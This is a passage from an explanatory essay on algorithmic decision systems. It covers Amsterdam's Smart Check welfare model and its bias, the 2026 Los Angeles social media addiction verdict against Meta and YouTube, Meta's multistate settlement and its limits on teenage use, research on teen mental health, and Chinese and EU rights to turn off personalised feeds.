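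Software can also be more consistent than officials who follow their own suspicions. Amnesty reports that some Dutch civil servants called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest", so replacing the model with human judgement alone might not have been fairer. But consistency helps only if the rule is sound, and Robodebt went wrong because it treated every claimant's income in the same way.

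A sensible version of either system would have treated the computer's result as a reason to investigate. If a tax record shows A$26,000 and the claimant reported no income all year, the department has good reason to ask when the person earned the money, and it can then request the fortnightly figures from the employer before it sends a bill. This would cost more per case and recover less, but much of what Robodebt recovered was never owed.

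### Amsterdam's attempt at a fairer model

Amsterdam tried to build a better system for screening welfare applications. Its model, Smart Check, estimated which applications contained errors and flagged them for investigation, without automatically refusing them. According to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism group that published the code and data for its analysis, the model was meant to replicate the first screening by staff.

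The city avoided several of the tax office's mistakes. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* lists assessments of the effects on privacy and human rights. According to The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, Smart Check used an explainable boosting machine with 15 criteria, none of them sensitive characteristics. This type of model adds up a separate contribution from each criterion, so staff can see what raised a particular score.

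Smart Check was still biased. At first it wrongly singled out migrants and men too often. The developers then reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more and others for less. The revised model was biased against Dutch nationals and women instead, possibly because reweighting corrects a pattern in old files that new applicants may not follow. Amsterdam stopped using Smart Check in September 2023.

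*Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025) describes a disagreement that better engineering might not have settled. Paul de Koning, who worked on Smart Check for the city, saw it as progress towards a fairer and more transparent welfare system. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate, thought it put claimants' rights at risk in a way no technical adjustment could fix.

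The result partly supports each of them. The city's attention to bias helped it find the problem and stop, whereas Robodebt continued for almost three years after public criticism became intense. But careful design did not produce a fair model, and a less careful agency might have put the first version into general use. In May 2026 a Dutch commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026).

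## The Los Angeles trial and the laws on feeds

In March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles had to decide whether the companies behind Instagram and YouTube were to blame for what years of use had done to one young woman. This was a harder question than the one in the Robodebt case, where the court only had to examine a calculation that anyone could do by hand. Her lawsuit was the first of thousands of similar ones to reach a verdict. Meta has since agreed with most American states to change its apps for teenagers. China and the European Union have given people a right to turn off personalised recommendations.

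### What the jury decided

The plaintiff was a 20-year-old whom the court identified as K.G.M., or by her first name, Kaley. She said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. She sued Meta, Google (which owns YouTube), TikTok and Snap (which owns Snapchat). TikTok and Snap settled before the trial.

After five weeks, the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The technology site TechSpot puts Meta's share at $4.2 million and YouTube's at $1.8 million.

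Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, protects websites from liability for what their users post, so Kaley's lawyers blamed the design of the apps rather than any particular post. Their main examples were infinite scroll, which keeps adding posts so that a feed never ends, and autoplay, which starts the next video unless the viewer stops it. The companies objected throughout the trial that some of the evidence was about content rather than design.

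Meta's other defence was that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". But the jury could hold the companies liable if their apps had contributed substantially, even if Kaley had other troubles and social media wasn't the main cause. YouTube also argued that it is a video service and not social media, as the news agency AP (2026) reported.

Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Both companies filed notices of appeal in July and will submit their full arguments later, so the verdict is not yet a settled precedent.

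Most later test cases have ended before a verdict. According to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*, the next two teenagers chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district settled with all the companies. Meta then settled with two more teenagers just before and during jury selection for a second Los Angeles trial in October, leaving Snap as the only defendant. Schools may have a weaker case than individuals. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that a California appeals court agreed with a lower court that four school districts could not sue for negligence or nuisance.

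### Knowledge and intention

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, so the verdict does not mean that Meta or Google wanted to harm Kaley. The punitive damages required more than negligence, because California law allows them only for malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes knowingly disregarding other people's safety, so a jury can punish a company that knew of a danger and carried on, even if it never aimed to cause harm.

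Drift is therefore a poor description of what the plaintiffs alleged. Infinite scroll and autoplay keep people watching, as intended. On the plaintiffs' account, the features worked as designed, and the harm was a side effect that the companies should have prevented.

More evidence about what Meta knew came out that August in a separate trial in Oakland, where 29 states accused the company of designing addictive apps and hiding the risks. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who had worked on safety, testified that the company was obsessed with increasing its user numbers, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). He also said internal studies found that young users had harmful experiences far more often than Meta admitted in public.

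The states also questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about "Take a Break", a feature that nudges teenagers to close the app. He had promoted it publicly, but an internal document showed that only 1.8 per cent of teenagers used it, according to the National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation*. That figure is good evidence that the feature could not have protected many people, but weaker evidence about Meta's motives, since teenagers may not have wanted to be interrupted.

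If Béjar is right, Meta could both see the harm and change the product, unlike the engineer in the opening example, who sees only that a viewer paused for twelve seconds. The internal documents about Facebook's 2018 ranking change also support this. But Meta denied the states' allegations, and the Oakland case settled in its second week, so the jury never decided whom to believe.

### Whether design can be separated from content

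Some of the verdict's strongest critics also dislike Meta. In Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), Mike Masnick calls Meta a terrible company but thinks the design theory could destroy Section 230. He imagines an Instagram where every video shows paint drying. He argues that nobody would become addicted to it, even with the same infinite scroll and autoplay, so any harm must come from what people post.

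He also quotes Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, who calls the line between design and content "illusory" because a platform's design consists of decisions about how to present other people's posts. Masnick worries most about small websites. Every forum has to sort its posts, even if it only puts the newest first, and a lawsuit that Meta could easily afford might close a small forum.

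The paint-drying example shows that design can't do the harm alone, but design may still contribute to it. Kleinberg and colleagues' party guest would have had no trouble with a refilled bowl of salad or a bowl of potato chips that nobody refilled. Testing the claim about autoplay requires keeping the videos the same and comparing people who have autoplay with people who don't.

Goldman's objection is harder to answer for ranking than for autoplay. Autoplay works the same way whatever the next video is, but a recommender chooses that video based on its content and how people have reacted to similar ones, which looks much more like an editor's decision. The design theory may therefore work better against the features around a recommender, such as autoplay, than against the recommender itself.

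American courts have so far mostly sided with the states on such questions. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that Section 230 does not bar the state's design claims against Meta. California requires a parent's consent before a platform shows a minor a personalised feed. Meta's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) challenges those restrictions as a violation of free speech. A federal judge ruled in August 2026 that algorithmic feeds for minors are not protected speech, according to PPC Land (2026), an online advertising trade publication.

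### The evidence on teenagers' mental health

Researchers disagree about how much social media harms teenagers in general. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 British and American teenagers and found that technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the differences in well-being (a correlation of about 0.06). Some of that association may arise because unhappy teenagers turn to their phones. The US National Academies reviewed the research in *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2023) and concluded that it did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level.

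The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media are a major cause of the rise in teenage anxiety and depression since the early 2010s. Candice Odgers, another psychologist, replied in *Nature* that the studies he relies on mostly find correlations.

*Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, provides better evidence of cause. Facebook first opened to American colleges one group at a time, so the study compares students who already had it with students who did not. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, probably because they compared themselves unfavourably with others.

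That is a small average effect on college students, not on children. It is also weak evidence about ranking, because most colleges already had Facebook when it introduced its news feed in September 2006. If comparison with others is the main problem, hiding the number of likes might help more than changing the order of posts.

As with the chatbot experiments, a small average effect can hide serious harm to a few people. If social media lowered the well-being of 5 per cent of teenagers by 0.8 standard deviations and did nothing to the rest, the average would fall by only 0.04. Kaley could therefore be right about her own case even if Orben and Przybylski are right about teenagers in general. Her lawyers still had to show that she was one of the teenagers it had harmed, and nobody can observe how she would have grown up without Instagram.

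### What Meta agreed to pay

Meta settled with the states on 26 August 2026 without admitting liability, and the judge approved the deal the same day. It covers 47 states, Washington, D.C., and three territories. News reports gave its value as $17 billion, $17.1 billion or $18 billion, depending on what they included. PPC Land worked through the payment schedules:

| Payment | Guaranteed | Conditional | Maximum |
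|---|---|---|---|
| To the states, over ten years | $11.66bn | $5.02bn | $16.68bn |
| For older privacy claims about Cambridge Analytica | $0.46bn | None | $0.46bn |
| **Total before legal costs** | **$12.12bn** | **$5.02bn** | **$17.14bn** |
| For the states' legal costs | $0.08bn | None | $0.08bn |
| **Total** | **$12.19bn** | **$5.02bn** | **$17.21bn** |

The $17.1 billion figure therefore appears to leave out legal costs. The $18 billion also includes a separate agreement with Texas for up to $1 billion (Mekelburg, *Meta's $18 billion social media settlement*). The maximum payments total about $18.2 billion, which Meta rounds down. The payment schedules show that the $17.1 billion is close to the maximum, although the Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Dan Rayfield Announces Landmark Settlement* (2026) calls it "guaranteed".

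Meta owes the conditional money only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar limits on teenagers' use and its richest rivals make comparable payments. The guaranteed part, spread over ten years, is less than Meta's profit of roughly $16 billion in a single recent quarter. The changes to its products could therefore matter more than the payments.

New Mexico did not join the settlement and has two cases against Meta. The first concerned children's safety. In March 2026 a jury imposed $375 million in penalties, and in August a judge added $567 million for teenage mental health and limited under-18s to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day.

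The second case, which did not concern addictive feeds, led to a far larger penalty of $25 billion in October. A jury had found that 26 of 29 statements by Meta and its leaders, on matters such as data privacy and hate speech, were misleading, according to *Meta ordered to pay $25bn to New Mexico* (2026). Meta says it will appeal and calls the lawsuit an attempt to tax speech.

### What changes for teenagers

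The settlement changes both what teenagers can see and how long they can spend looking at it:

- Teenagers can choose a feed that shows only accounts they follow, newest first. Meta must offer it when it identifies a new teenage account and every 90 days after that, unless the teenager turns the reminders off. It may not preselect an answer.
- Teenagers can turn autoplay off, and parents can require it to stay off.
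- By default, teenagers get two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can relax these limits.
- The apps must pause after 60 and 90 minutes of daily use and show a notice after 15 minutes without a break.
- Meta must hide the number of likes by default.
- Meta must interrupt repeated exposure to posts that are acceptable singly but harmful in volume, such as posts about weight loss.

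The new feed option and the pauses are due by late December 2026, and the time limits are due by late February 2027, so nobody can measure their effects yet. An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance and publish summaries.

EPIC, an American privacy group, makes the main criticism of the settlement in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). Meta can still collect behavioural data and use it to hold teenagers' attention, and the unpersonalised feed is optional rather than the default. "Take a Break" is a discouraging precedent for optional features, although Meta must offer the new feed repeatedly. EPIC would let platforms personalise default feeds using only users' stated preferences, much like the feeds that users described to a chatbot in Popowski and colleagues' experiment.

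Béjar has a similar complaint about the time limit. In comments published by PBS, he compared it to allowing someone "two hours of cigarettes a day" and said that what the feed delivers is still as bad for teenagers. But the limit does change the company's incentives. Suppose three teenagers spend 40, 100 and 200 minutes a day on Instagram, and a more tempting feed would raise each figure by a fifth without a limit.

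| | Original feed | More tempting feed | Minutes gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 340 | 408 | 68 |
| Two-hour limit | 260 | 288 | 28 |

Under the limit, Meta gains nothing by tempting the heaviest user, who has already used up the two hours. But it gains as much as before from tempting the other two users, so it still has a reason to do so. Meta could also promote videos of at least 22 minutes, which don't count toward the limit, though it is not allowed to suggest them to a teenager who has just run out of time.

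Critics also object to the way Meta will identify teenagers. Meta must assess the age of every user in the states that settled, and if it has not assessed a new user after 14 days, it must treat that user as a teenager. The digital rights group EFF (2026) considers the settlement a bad deal for all users, not only young ones. The system needs data about adults to protect children, though Meta must delete data it collects only to check ages once it no longer needs them.

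Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, said that teenagers who reach a limit on one app "simply move to another". Meta has an interest in saying so, since it wants its rivals to accept the same limits. If he is right, the settlement could cut the time teenagers spend on Meta's apps without giving them any more sleep. Researchers could test this by comparing teenagers' total screen time and sleep in Florida, which stayed out of the settlement, and in neighbouring states before and after February 2027. The comparison would fail if Meta applied the same limits in Florida anyway.

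### Switching recommendations off

China and the European Union introduced their rights to an unpersonalised feed before Meta's settlement, and for adults as well as teenagers.

| Rule | Who gets the choice | What replaces the personalised feed |
|---|---|---|
| China, since March 2022 | All users | A feed that ignores personal characteristics, or no recommendations |
| EU, since August 2023 for the first large platforms | Users of the largest platforms | At least one option not based on profiling |
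| Meta settlement, due December 2026 | Teenagers in the states that settled | Posts from followed accounts, newest first |

The Chinese rule requires companies to stop recommendations immediately when a user switches them off. CSIS's *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, a translation of a 2022 Chinese article, describes an early test of these switches. Its author found them on the question-and-answer site Zhihu and the shopping site Taobao, but several major apps had hidden them so well that even an IT professional needed some effort to find them. The author suggests that companies should have to ask permission before they personalise anything, since a switch is effectively useless if most people cannot find it.

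One person carried out this compliance test soon after the rule took effect. It did not measure how many people turned recommendations off or whether doing so benefited them. The new right had evidently not ended personalised feeds, because the sleep-reminder campaign ran in the same year on an app where the recommender still chose what people saw.

In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a version of each recommender that does not use profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled for the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, which had complained that Facebook and Instagram kept returning people to the personalised feed. The court ordered Meta to remember users' choices or pay €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

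A feed without profiling can still maximise engagement. TikTok's version shows videos that are popular locally or worldwide, so what other people watch still determines what appears. MusicLab's popularity list used no personal data but influenced which songs succeeded. The option in Meta's settlement is stricter because it doesn't rank posts by popularity either.

The closest evidence on the effect of such a switch comes from the experiment by Guess and colleagues, in which a chronological feed reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Instagram but showed them more untrustworthy content. The researchers assigned adults to the feed, so the result may not hold for teenagers who choose it.

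In July 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings that Instagram and Facebook break the Digital Services Act through addictive design, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations. If the Commission confirms the findings, it can fine Meta up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. Meta's American settlement leaves infinite scroll in place, though the compulsory pauses will interrupt it for teenagers.
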